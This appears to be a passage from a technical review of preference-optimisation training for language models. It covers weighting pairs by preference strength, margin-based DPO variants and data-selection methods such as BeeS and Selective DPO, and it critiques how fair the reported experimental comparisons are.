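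The researchers had more success with reward models that predict a range of opinions. One estimates an average and spread for each response and had an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Another predicts how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5 and had an AUROC of 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These results are well short of reliable detection, but they show that some of the information missing from a single gap can be learned from individual votes.

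### Asking which preference is stronger

Since people compare more consistently than they rate, developers could also ask them to compare preferences. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* proposes showing an annotator two labelled pairs and asking which preference is stronger. The answer gives no number, so the training method, DPO-PoP, takes the offset from the model itself:

loss = −log σ(u_strong − u_weak)

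u_strong and u_weak are the implicit gaps of the stronger and weaker preferences. The method treats u_weak as a constant when it computes the gradient, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. To stabilise training, it also keeps u_weak between 0 and 10 and calculates it from a slowly changing copy of the model.

Only the stronger preference in each comparison trains the model, so the choice of comparisons acts as a hidden weight on each pair. By default, there are twice as many comparisons as preferences. If developers draw the comparisons at random, each preference appears in four on average. The strongest preference then trains the model about four times, one of median strength about twice, and the weakest never. Iterative sampling instead compares every preference with the same number of weaker ones, so all count about equally.

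The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback and used the dataset's scores to decide which preferences were stronger. A reward model compared each method's answers with DPO's:

| Method | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Wins against DPO | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
| Offset equal to the score gap | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Loss multiplied by the score gap | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
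| DPO-PoP, iterative sampling | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| DPO-PoP, random sampling | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

With random sampling, DPO-PoP's lead over the rating-based offset is within the margin of error for wins against DPO and slightly outside it for the length-controlled win rate. With iterative sampling, the model ranked far more held-out pairs correctly but wrote worse answers, apparently because learning weak preferences made it learn strong ones less well. DPO-PoP had twice as many training examples as the other methods. When the researchers gave those methods a second pass through the data, wins against DPO fell to 56.1% for the rating-based offset and rose to 59.5% for the multiplied loss, both below DPO-PoP's 62.4%.

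This experiment can't show that comparing preferences gives better information than rating responses, because both methods used the same scores. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1-mini compared preferences drawn from a set of 5,000. Using these comparisons, DPO-PoP won 62.2% against DPO, compared with 56.9% for offsets from the original scores, but the length-controlled win rates were too close to tell the two methods apart. The methods also differed in both the judge and the question it answered. Neither experiment had people compare preferences, so neither tested the claim that people would find this easier than rating responses.

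Some of DPO-PoP's benefit may come from having a varying offset at all, whether or not it reflects the strength of the preference. In a test with simulated noise, the researchers made comparisons of which preference was stronger less reliable, especially when the two were similar in strength. At the highest noise level, these comparisons would be right only 64% of the time even when the two score gaps differed by 9 points, so most were close to random. DPO-PoP still had a 59% win rate against DPO, compared with 56% at the lowest noise level. Results did get worse when the researchers instead flipped answers at random regardless of the gaps.

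### The case for cardinal feedback

Ordinal feedback records only which response is better, while cardinal feedback also records by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that developers need cardinal feedback because training involves trade-offs between prompts. In one DPO run, they found that the loss rose on 27 of 100 sampled validation pairs, although the average loss fell.

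The proof uses two models and two prompts, with each model giving the better answer to a different prompt. Suppose one developer cares mainly about the first prompt and another cares mainly about the second. They agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they produce the same labels. Any training method that uses only these labels, however many there are, must choose the same model for both developers, and that model is wrong for one of them.

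The proof assumes that labels always follow the true order. If judges make random errors, how often they choose each response carries some information about the strength of the preference, but it depends on the gap divided by the noise. So judges might reject dangerous medical advice no more unanimously than a spelling mistake, even though the advice is much worse.

Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers how much they would pay, from a fixed budget, to replace one response with the other. They collected over 25,000 of these judgements, and labellers reported that each judgement took roughly 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. The training loss is the squared error used in distillation, but the target is the payment instead of the difference between a reward model's scores.

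In a small test, labellers judged three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the model the labeller preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for DPO. This is the most direct evidence for the argument, because the labellers themselves chose between the models.

The results from full training are more mixed. On held-out pairs, the model trained on payments favoured the preferred response 51.6% of the time, and the DPO model 51.1%. With each pair weighted by its payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on differences of style, 66.7% to 55.6%. Training on payments thus seems to have shifted effort towards the pairs that labellers valued most, as intended, without making the model better at predicting preferences overall. It also raised the Arena-Hard score from 3.8% to 5.9%, but both scores are low and the paper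 gives no margin of error for them.

### Comparing one person's strength with another's

Two labellers who offer the same amount may not have equally strong preferences, because one may have more money to spend. The labellers also only stated what they would pay and never actually paid. Whitfill and Slocum assume that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a given person, and they divide each labeller's stated amounts by that labeller's standard deviation.

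This adjustment puts everyone on the same scale by assuming that everyone's preferences vary equally in strength. If one labeller's payments typically vary by $10 and another's by $1, then $10 from the first counts the same as $1 from the second. That is right if the first labeller is simply freer with money, but wrong if that person cares ten times as much about the differences, and we can't tell which is true from the payments alone.

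Whitfill and Slocum's theory treats the developer's preference as the only one that matters, which avoids having to weigh different people's preferences against each other. This could work for a company with a written policy, whose labellers would estimate how much each difference matters under that policy, but not for a dataset meant to represent users. Zhang and colleagues found pairs with strong preferences on both sides, and a single gap for such a pair has to reflect some judgement about whose preference counts for more. ResponseRank never directly compares one annotator's stated strength with another's, but it trains a single reward model on everyone's choices, so annotators who label more pairs have more influence.

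## Whether weighting changes the final model or only the path to it

An accurate measure of preference strength is useful only if it changes the trained model. Weighting pairs by it could change the model that training ends with, or only how fast training gets there. Which of these happens depends on the loss function for a single pair, and for a whole dataset it also depends on how long training lasts and whether the model can fit every pair.

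### The best gap under each loss

Suppose a pair's label says "A wins" with probability q and "B wins" the rest of the time, and let u be the implicit gap in A's favour. If labels for A have a weight of g₊ and labels for B have a weight of g₋, the average loss is

−q · g₊ · log σ(u) − (1 − q) · g₋ · log σ(−u)

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which means

q · g₊ · σ(−u) = (1 − q) · g₋ · σ(u)

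Since σ(u)/σ(−u) = e^u, the best implicit gap is

u = log(q/(1 − q)) + log(g₊/g₋)

Qu and colleagues derived this formula for their weighting network. If both labels have the same weight, the second term is zero, so a pair weight that ignores the label's direction doesn't change the best gap. For q = 0.9, the best gap is 2.20 whether the weight is 1 or 100. Tripling the weight is like counting every vote three times, which turns 90 to 10 into 270 to 30 and keeps the ratio the same.

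Weights change the best gap when they depend on which response the label favours. If annotators who choose A call it "much better" and those who choose B call it "slightly better", weighting each vote by its grade (3 or 1) raises the best gap to 3.30. MADPO uses the same effect when it gives less weight to close pairs whose labels contradict its reward model. Such weights can also correct for label errors. If random errors reverse 20% of the labels, A's share falls from 90% to 74%, and labels for A then need 3.2 times the weight of labels for B to restore the original gap.

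Weights taken from the model's own confidence also depend on which response won. If a label for A has weight σ(u), a label for B has weight σ(−u). Both labels then push u equally hard in opposite directions, with a factor of σ(u) · σ(−u), so the more common label always wins and the gap grows without limit, even for a vote of 52 to 48. This assumes that the training code "detaches" the weight, meaning it treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) explains that without this step a model could lower its loss by changing the weight. The paper also describes weighted preference optimisation (WPO), whose weights depend on how likely the current model is to write the two responses. Those weights don't depend on which response won, so they don't change the best gap.

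An offset moves the best gap even if it is the same in both directions. With an offset of m, the average loss is

−q · log σ(u − m) − (1 − q) · log σ(−u − m)

For q = 0.9 and m = 1, the best gap rises from 2.20 to about 3.10. For q = 0.52, it rises from 0.08 to 0.15. For an exact tie, it stays at zero, because the offset can only amplify a preference already in the labels.

The next table compares a pair whose labels favour A 90% of the time with a pair that has a single label, as in most datasets:

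| Loss | Best gap, 90% of labels favour A | Best gap, one label for A |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.20 | Infinite |
| Weight of 3 for either label | 2.20 | Infinite |
| Weight of 3 for A, 1 for B | 3.30 | Infinite |
| Offset of 1 in both directions | 3.10 | Infinite |
| Beta doubled for this pair | 1.10 | Infinite |
| Soft label of 0.9 for the recorded winner | 1.52 | 2.20 |
| IPO | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The row for beta measures u with the original beta. Doubling beta halves the best gap because the labels determine the product of beta and the log-ratio difference. A pair weight and a separate beta for each pair therefore have different effects, although both multiply the gradient.

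When a pair has one hard label, the best gap stays infinite under any finite weight or offset, and only soft labels or squared errors make it finite. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) avoids the problem in its theoretical analysis by using both possible labels in every update, each in proportion to its probability, but ordinary preference data doesn't supply the second label.

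### A lead that matters less over time

If the best gap is infinite for every pair, a weight can affect only how large the pair's gap gets before training stops. For a single pair trained alone, if the bracketed term in its gradient keeps the same direction and size, u grows at a rate proportional to w · σ(−u), where w is the pair weight. Tripling the weight then has the same effect as training for three times as many steps.

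When an unweighted pair reaches u = 2, the same pair with a weight of 3 has reached 3.14, and the model gives the label probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 respectively. When the unweighted pair reaches 6, the weighted one is at 7.11, and both probabilities are above 0.99. The difference in u approaches log 3 (1.10), but it matters less and less because the model already separates the pair. An offset of 1.10 eventually produces the same difference, so for an isolated pair, weighting and an offset become nearly interchangeable over a long training run.

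Real training runs are short. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) reports that the released DPO recipe for a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, goes through 378,301 pairs once, in 2,955 steps.

The gaps may stay small even after several passes over the data. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback for six passes with a beta of 0.01. The average loss on held-out pairs fell from 0.69 to 0.52, the value it would have if every pair had a gap of 0.38. Weights can still make a considerable difference at gaps of that size.

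### How weights faded in classifiers

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, showed that weights can lose their effect in long runs. They trained networks for 1,000 passes to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, with weight ratios of up to 256 to 1 between the classes. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but networks with very different weights ended up making similar predictions. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed about a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random seed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first combines nine seeds for each weighting by majority vote, which removes some random variation.

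The same thing happened when they trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. But with the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, and developers usually train BERT on this kind of task for three or four.

Theory for linear networks suggests an explanation. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making its outputs larger. The examples nearest the boundary between the classes then dominate the loss, and training moves the boundary as far from them as possible. The boundary's final position therefore depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights.

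Byrd and Lipton found three ways to make the effect of weighting last. One was to penalise large parameters, which stops the outputs from growing indefinitely. A similar penalty in preference training would give a pair with one label a finite best gap that depends on its weight. If 0.05u² is added to the loss, where u is the gap, the best gap is 1.63 for a weight of 1 and 2.43 for a weight of 3. The OLMo 2 recipe sets its parameter penalty to zero.

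Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals passing between a network's layers, also preserved some of the effect, though Byrd and Lipton could not say exactly why. Leaving out some examples in one class, instead of giving them less weight, also clearly changed the network's predictions. Discarding near-ties, as the Llama 3 team did, could therefore change the final model even if giving them less weight would not.

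These experiments covered only classification. DPO uses the same kind of logistic loss, but it's uncertain how far the result carries over to a model that writes text. A direct test would train weighted and unweighted DPO models on the same pairs for many passes and check whether their answers become more alike.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out the theory for linear models. If some setting of the parameters classifies every example correctly, weights don't change the direction in which the parameters end up pointing. They do change the speed. The remaining distance from that direction is at most proportional to

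(log n + D + M) / log t

where n is the number of examples, t is the number of steps, M is the limit on how extreme the weights can be, and D is the KL divergence between the ideal weights and the actual ones. The ideal weights are concentrated on the examples nearest the boundary, which gives some support to the methods that favour close pairs.

The logarithm makes convergence extremely slow. Halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, so a run of 2,955 steps would have to be extended to about 8.7 million. Models trained with different weights may eventually converge to the same solution, but a normal preference run stops long before that happens.

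Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about speed. They argue that DPO converges faster on pairs with large gaps in both the true reward and the model's own log-ratios. But they measure convergence by the size of the gradient, which is small on well-separated pairs anyway. Their theorem also limits a sampling factor to values below 1, which would select such pairs less often than uniform sampling does, while their conclusion needs a factor above 1. Like the speed result of Xu and colleagues, their claim is about the path, not the final model.

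### When pairs compete for the same parameters

Weights have a lasting effect when the model can't fit every pair. Suppose the longer response wins a decisive pair and the shorter response wins a near-tie, and the model can learn only a general preference for long or short responses. A single gap u then describes both pairs. The decisive pair counts as a vote for "longer" and the near-tie as a vote for "shorter", so the formula for the best gap applies, with their weights as g₊ and g₋. Equal weights give a best gap of 0. Weights of 3 and 1 give 1.10, a 75% preference for the longer response.

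Neither weight depends on which response its own pair's label favours, but together the two weights determine the direction of the shared preference. Weighting by the recorded gap can therefore change what a model learns, even though it doesn't change the best gap for an isolated pair.

If the model can also learn what distinguishes the two prompts, it can fit both labels. Xu and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models by dividing the data into a part the model can separate and a part it cannot. The weights determine a unique, finite solution for the inseparable part but affect only the speed of training on the separable part.

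Large language models can probably memorise most preference datasets if they train for long enough. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, the effect of the weights faded even when the researchers reversed 5% of the labels, because the network could fit the wrong labels too. But a model that sees each pair only once or twice has to rely more on patterns that many pairs share. When those patterns conflict, weights can affect which ones the model applies to new prompts.

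### The step-size confound

When weighting improves a model, the cause may be the size of the updates rather than the choice of pairs. If the weights average 2, plain gradient descent takes steps about twice as large, as if the developers had doubled the learning rate. Changing beta has a similar side effect, because beta multiplies the gradient coefficient.

Kruzhilov measured this effect by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on HelpSteer3 with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. As beta rose from 0.0005 to 0.01, the initial gradient rose in proportion, to within about 2%. The experiment also measured how far each model moved from the reference model:

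| Beta | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 |

Developers usually think of beta as the strength of the penalty for drifting, so the smallest beta should allow the most movement. Instead, movement peaked at an intermediate value. Kruzhilov explains this by assuming that a pair effectively stops training the model once its gradient coefficient falls below some tolerance τ. If h is the implicit gap before multiplication by beta, this happens when β · σ(−βh) = τ, or

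h = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

The coefficient starts at β/2, so if β is below 2τ, the coefficient is too small from the start and the model barely moves. As β increases, h rises to a peak at about β = 4.6τ and then falls. The curve fits the measurements well with τ at about 0.0006, but that value of τ came from the same runs, so the fit isn't an independent test.

The effect is harder to see in ordinary DPO training, which mostly uses Adam and AdamW. These optimisers divide each parameter's average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so a factor that multiplies every gradient cancels. Kruzhilov estimates that this cancellation fails only when beta is about 0.00001 or smaller, and developers typically use values between 0.01 and 0.2.

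Adam doesn't completely remove the confound when weights vary during training. Its averages adjust gradually, so a batch with unusually large weights can still cause an unusually large update. Adam also preserves the intended effect of weighting, since tripling a pair's weight still triples its contribution to the batch's gradient.

The difference may not show up in loss curves. Kruzhilov compared two runs on UltraFeedback, again with plain gradient descent. One had a beta of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, and the other had twice the beta and half the learning rate. From the end of the first pass onward, their losses on held-out pairs stayed within 0.005 of each other. Yet the first model moved about three times as far from the reference model, and the length-controlled win rates differed by about 14 percentage points. The DPO loss depends only on u, and a large change in the model with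 a small beta can produce the same u as a smaller change with a larger beta.

Kruzhilov divides the loss by beta to remove beta's direct effect on the size of the updates. To check the reasoning, Kruzhilov also ran an experiment that multiplied the learning rate by beta, which should make the new loss produce the same updates as ordinary DPO. The two versions behaved almost identically. Over eight matched pairs of runs on HelpSteer3, their scores on two instruction-following tests did not differ significantly, though eight pairs are too few to rule out a small difference.

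### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of training with and without pair weights starts by scaling the weights so that the average gradient is the same in both versions. At the first step, an average weight of 1 roughly achieves this, because every pair has the same sigmoid factor. Later, the average gradients no longer match, because the model learns pairs with large weights sooner and their sigmoid factors shrink. Researchers therefore also need to tune the learning rate separately for each version.

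Another useful control is to shuffle the weights among the pairs, which keeps the same set of weights but removes their connection to preference strength. If shuffled weights worked as well as the real ones, the recorded gaps could not explain the improvement. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) describes a similar control for reinforcement learning, in which researchers would shuffle extra reward scores among responses to the same prompt.

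Some studies have parts of this design. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned each loss and then plotted win rates against KL divergence, which lets readers compare losses at the same distance from the reference model, but none of those losses weights pairs by recorded strength. *HelpSteer2-Preference* uses such weights but does not scale them to an average of 1. It does tune the learning rate for each loss in its reward-model comparison, which partly makes up for the missing scaling.

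*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) came closer to matching the scale, but it weights individual tokens instead of pairs. A token in the rejected response gets less weight if making it less likely would also work against the chosen response. The weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73, whereas DPO gives every token a weight of 1, so the method also weakens the overall penalty on rejected responses. With a beta of 0.1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 41.99 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 41.02 with DPO.

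To test whether the benefit comes only from a weaker penalty, Dutulescu and colleagues tried uniform and random weights with the same average as their method's weights. Both did worse, so the benefit depends at least partly on which tokens get the weight. When they varied beta, they used the same learning rate for DPO and their own method, so tuning DPO separately might narrow the gap.

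## Whether clearer pairs teach more per example

If weights mainly change how fast a model learns, their practical value is that developers might need fewer pairs. A method's sample efficiency is the number of preference pairs it needs to reach a given score. If a model needs either 6,000 selected pairs or 30,000 random pairs to reach a win rate of 20%, each selected pair is worth five random ones.

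Filtering gives some pairs a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0, so experiments that train on selected pairs are the most direct test of whether models learn more per example from clearer pairs.

### What a fair test needs

Papers on data selection often report that training on a small subset beat training on the full dataset. This doesn't show that the selection rule worked, because a random subset might have done nearly as well. The right control is a random subset of the same size.

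Both runs also need the same number of updates. If each run goes through its data twice, a subset a tenth of the size gets a tenth of the updates, and the model trained on everything may do worse only because it trained for too long. Finally, researchers have to tune the learning rate for each subset. Loss falls faster on clear pairs than on near-ties, so a learning rate that suits one subset may be too low for the other.

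### Combining two gaps

*Less is More* argues for using pairs with large gaps because noise makes a model underestimate preferences. Suppose the true gap between two responses is 2, and random error moves the judged gap to 1 or 3 with equal probability. The better response then wins 73% or 95% of the time, or 84% on average, so a model fitted to these outcomes learns a gap of only 1.67. Choosing pairs with large judged gaps has the opposite effect, because it favours pairs whose gap the error has inflated. The argument requires these two errors to roughly cancel, and there is no guarantee that they will.

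The selection method, BeeS, combines each pair's recorded gap from a public reward model with its implicit gap from a small, briefly trained language model. BeeS limits each gap to a range from −2 to an upper bound set by the data, then rescales it to a probability between 0 and 1. With an upper bound of 6, a gap of zero becomes 0.25, so a zero gap from either source counts against the pair. The two probabilities are combined as

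p = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 give 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.25 give 0.75. BeeS keeps the pairs with the highest results.

The researchers first trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs chosen in different ways. GPT-4 judged the answers:

| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50% | 84.25% | 82.86% |
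| Largest recorded gaps | 66.25% | 82.25% | 91.18% |
| Recorded gaps near zero | 42.00% | 76.50% | 73.29% |
| Largest implicit gaps | 30.75% | 92.25% | 89.81% |
| Implicit gaps near zero | 43.00% | 81.25% | 77.14% |
| BeeS | 83.25% | 90.25% | 91.68% |
| Full dataset | 36.75% | 92.00% | 80.99% |

Near-ties did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons, while pairs with large gaps did better than random pairs in four of the six. BeeS beat random selection on all three datasets.

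The last row shows why the full dataset is a poor control. On Reddit summaries, a model trained on 2,000 random pairs did better than one trained on all 92,858. Every run went through its data twice at the same learning rate, so the full run had about 46 times as many updates. More data from the same source shouldn't hurt a well-tuned model, so the full run had probably trained too long.

A second experiment used 6,000 pairs, about a tenth of UltraFeedback, to train Llama 3 8B. The researchers also tried a version of the dataset with new responses, written by the instruction-tuned Llama model. The table gives length-controlled win rates:

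| Training pairs | Base model, original responses | Instruction-tuned, original responses | Base model, new responses | Instruction-tuned, new responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.61% | 22.92% | 9.61% | 22.92% |
| Random | 12.33% | 22.74% | 11.58% | 31.51% |
| Largest recorded gaps | 16.61% | 26.28% | 21.11% | 35.10% |
| Largest implicit gaps | 19.33% | 29.71% | 18.88% | 33.71% |
| BeeS | 19.53% | 30.03% | 21.67% | 36.36% |
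| Full dataset | 17.32% | 28.64% | 19.92% | 32.31% |

BeeS beat random selection by 5 to 10 points, which is strong evidence that the choice of pairs mattered under these settings. Its lead over the full dataset was only 1.4 to 4.1 points. The paper's figure of about four points refers to raw win rates, which are not adjusted for length.

Some of the lead over random selection may be due to faster learning. With the original responses, training on the random subset left the instruction-tuned model's score unchanged, while training on the full dataset added almost six points. The random run may have been too short for its learning rate. Training loss fell fastest on the pairs chosen by BeeS, which is an advantage in a short run, and a higher learning rate for the random pairs might have narrowed the difference.

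Lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 made the selected pairs more effective. With the new responses, training on 3,000 of them roughly matched training on a dataset twenty times as large. But with the original responses and the same beta, two instruction-tuned models trained on 6,000 large-gap pairs sometimes produced repeated or garbled text, and their win rates dropped by more than ten points.

These results conflict with Qi and colleagues' view that pairs with the smallest implicit gaps are the most valuable. In *Less is More*, training on the 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative implicit gaps gave a win rate of 37.02%, less than half that of random pairs. The two studies computed the gap with different models, so a model's disagreement with the labels may not mean the same thing in both.

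### Dropping pairs that are too hard

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, define a pair's difficulty by how late in training a model learns to tell the preferred response from the rejected one, when it has not trained on that pair. Models learned 300 test pairs in a similar order across 40 runs, which used different training samples and four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters.

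Tracking every pair through training takes a lot of compute, so Selective DPO uses the DPO loss on held-out pairs instead. It splits the dataset in half, trains a model on each half and measures each model's loss on the other half. It does this for three different splits and averages each pair's three losses. It then keeps the half of the dataset with the lowest averages and trains on it from easy to hard. Since the loss falls as u rises, this keeps the pairs with the largest implicit gaps.

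On UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% with DPO to 27.1% with Selective DPO for Mistral 7B, and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama 3 8B. Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for Selective DPO but took the DPO results from Meng and colleagues. Raw win rates rose more, by 16.4 and 9.8 points, partly because Selective DPO favours longer answers.

In another experiment, which is closer to a fair test, the researchers tracked win rate while training on all the pairs in random order, all the pairs sorted from easy to hard, or only the easy pairs in random order. At the same stage of training, models trained on easy pairs had higher win rates, for all four models and both datasets. The researchers had tuned the learning rate for the random order and reused it for the others, so tuning can't explain the advantage. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, which suggests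 the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

Recorded gaps from GPT-4 and from a reward model overlapped heavily between the easy, medium and difficult groups, so the difficult pairs were not necessarily near-ties. The results therefore support training on pairs that similar models learn easily, but they do not show that a larger recorded gap makes a pair more useful.

Gao and colleagues also doubt that wrong labels explain the difficulty, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help. But this test is weak, because if a quarter of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would leave three-quarters wrong. When the researchers looked at three of the very hardest pairs, they judged two to be mislabelled.

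Larger models benefited from more of the hard pairs. When Qwen 2.5 models were trained on about 7,000 pairs, ordered from easy to hard, the win rate peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. The peaks come from curves fitted to ten runs per model, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Leaving out hard pairs can also weaken some of a model's skills. Many pairs of moderate difficulty involved arithmetic or languages other than English. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Mistral 7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back up to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the drop to answers in the wrong format. Even so, how many pairs are enough clearly depends on what the test measures.

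### A pair's value to a particular model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, measure a pair's value by its influence, which estimates how much training on it would lower the loss on a separate validation set:

influence = (average gradient of the validation loss) · (gradient of the pair's loss)

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, which means a small step to fit the pair also improves the fit to the validation set. Both gradients depend on the model's current parameters, so the same pair can help one model and harm another.

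The researchers sorted 5,000 pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. With the lowest third, the loss on test pairs rose. With the highest third, it fell and then rose, although the average implicit gap kept growing, which suggests overfitting to some of the pairs. Only the middle third lowered the loss steadily.

Computing influence for these 5,000 pairs took about ten hours for a model with one billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace it with two cheaper measures, which took five minutes. One is the implicit gap. The other is the pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a model trained on the validation set. They keep pairs that fall in the middle range on both measures, and compare the result with other subsets of the same size. The table shows how often the trained models beat their own starting versions on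 AlpacaEval, adjusted for length:

| Model | Share of pairs kept | Random | Chosen by GPT-4 scores | Chosen by a reward model | Middle range | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 75.93% | 81.09% | 83.76% | 87.08% | 78.41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64% | 64.12% | 63.81% | 69.35% | 71.52% | 63.85% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 64% | 64.03% | 67.10% | 70.91% | 76.03% | 67.05% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 52% | 68.16% | 70.96% | 70.83% | 76.43% | 66.17% |
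| Pythia 410M | 56% | 76.62% | 79.81% | 80.64% | 85.16% | 73.51% |

The middle-range pairs beat random ones by 7 to 12 points. However, the method also gets information from the validation set, a fifth of the original dataset, which the random baseline does not use. Counting those labels, the Llama run used about 71% of the dataset.

Zhang and colleagues found that the selected pairs overlapped less between model families than within one. But Gao and colleagues found that different models ranked pairs similarly by difficulty, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on pairs ordered by a 3-billion-parameter one did only slightly worse than with its own order. In *Less is More*, training on the selected tenth of the data beat training on the full dataset by 8.0 points on Mistral 7B and 6.5 on Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 0.2 on Qwen 2.5 14B. Models may largely agree on which pairs are hard but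 differ in how many of those pairs they can use.

### The gap or the better answer

Selecting pairs by their gap may work partly because large-gap pairs tend to have better chosen responses. None of the controls in *Less is More* selects pairs by the chosen response's score alone. The same problem affects an experiment in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*. An image generator learned faster and ended up better when it trained only on the pair with the largest gap among four images, but that pair always contains the best of the four.

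He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, tested the two separately. They collected responses from 17 language models, had a larger model score them from 0 to 9, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on 30,000 pairs at a time. Averaged over several benchmarks, the model scored 1.29 points higher when trained on pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 than on pairs whose scores differed by 1, and 5.42 points higher than on pairs whose scores differed by 4 or more.

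They then kept the distribution of gaps the same and varied the chosen response's score. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher than training on pairs where it scored 6 or less. When the researchers added their rules one at a time, with 14,000 pairs at each step, limiting the gap to 2 or 3 raised the average by 0.45 points, and requiring higher scores raised it by another 1.36. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found a similar imbalance between the effects of the gap and the chosen response's quality.

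Pairs with the largest gaps did worst in *AIR* but did well in *Less is More*, perhaps partly because of the length of training. A model learns quickly from very clear pairs and then has little left to learn from them, which would suit 6,000 pairs better than 30,000, but neither study tested this by varying the length of training.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, show more precisely where a larger gap stops helping. They had a model write 200 responses to each prompt, scored them with a reward model and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They picked the highest-scoring response, the lowest and five in between, which gives 21 ways to form a pair. They trained four models on each type of pair, using the same number of pairs each time. Pairs generally worked best when the chosen response scored at or near the top and the rejected response scored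 two standard deviations below the mean.

They repeated some of these tests with 400 responses per prompt and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. In the table below, the gaps are approximate, in standard deviations, and assume a normal distribution, in which the highest and lowest of 400 scores lie about three standard deviations from the mean:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Gap | Length-controlled win rate |
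|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Lowest | 6 | 42.01% |
| Highest | 2 below the mean | 5 | 49.09% |
| Highest | 1 below the mean | 4 | 48.27% |
| Highest | At the mean | 3 | 48.21% |
| Highest | 1 above the mean | 2 | 42.32% |
| Highest | 2 above the mean | 1 | 28.42% |
| 2 above the mean | Lowest | 5 | 39.35% |
| 2 above the mean | 2 below the mean | 4 | 50.71% |

When the chosen response was always the highest-scoring one, widening the score gap between it and the rejected response from one standard deviation to three added about 20 points. This is the best evidence that the gap itself matters, because the chosen responses stayed the same. Widening the gap from three to five added less than one point.

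The size of the gap probably does not explain the drop in win rate when pairs use the lowest-scoring response. Two rows have a gap of about 5, but the one that uses the lowest-scoring response has a win rate almost ten points lower. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to extreme outliers, since these pairs reached the lowest training loss without better answers. The worst of 400 attempts may also be broken in a way that the model hardly ever needs to avoid.

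Their own method uses the lowest-scoring of five responses as the rejected one and the highest-scoring response from a larger sample as the chosen one. Increasing that sample from 5 to 400 responses raised the win rate from 45.2% to 49.1%. Better chosen responses probably account for most of this gain, although the score gap between chosen and rejected responses also widened.

### Fewer updates or fewer labels

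How much these methods help depends on whether developers are short of labels or computation. *Less is More*, Selective DPO and Zhang and colleagues' method all choose among pairs that already have labels, so they can shorten the final training run but don't reduce the number of labels to collect. Selective DPO doesn't save computation either. Its six preliminary models, each trained on half the dataset, use as much data as three full passes, and the final run adds half a pass. BeeS needs much less computation, with only a short run on a small model and one round of scoring. Xiao and colleagues use few training pairs but generate hundreds of responses for each.

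To save labels, a method has to choose pairs before they are labelled. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of selection in online DPO, where the model keeps writing new responses and a judge labels some of them. In one version, the judge labelled random pairs. In the other, it labelled pairs chosen in two steps, first by taking the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then by taking the pairs with the largest implicit gap in either direction. Both versions had the same budget for labels and training.

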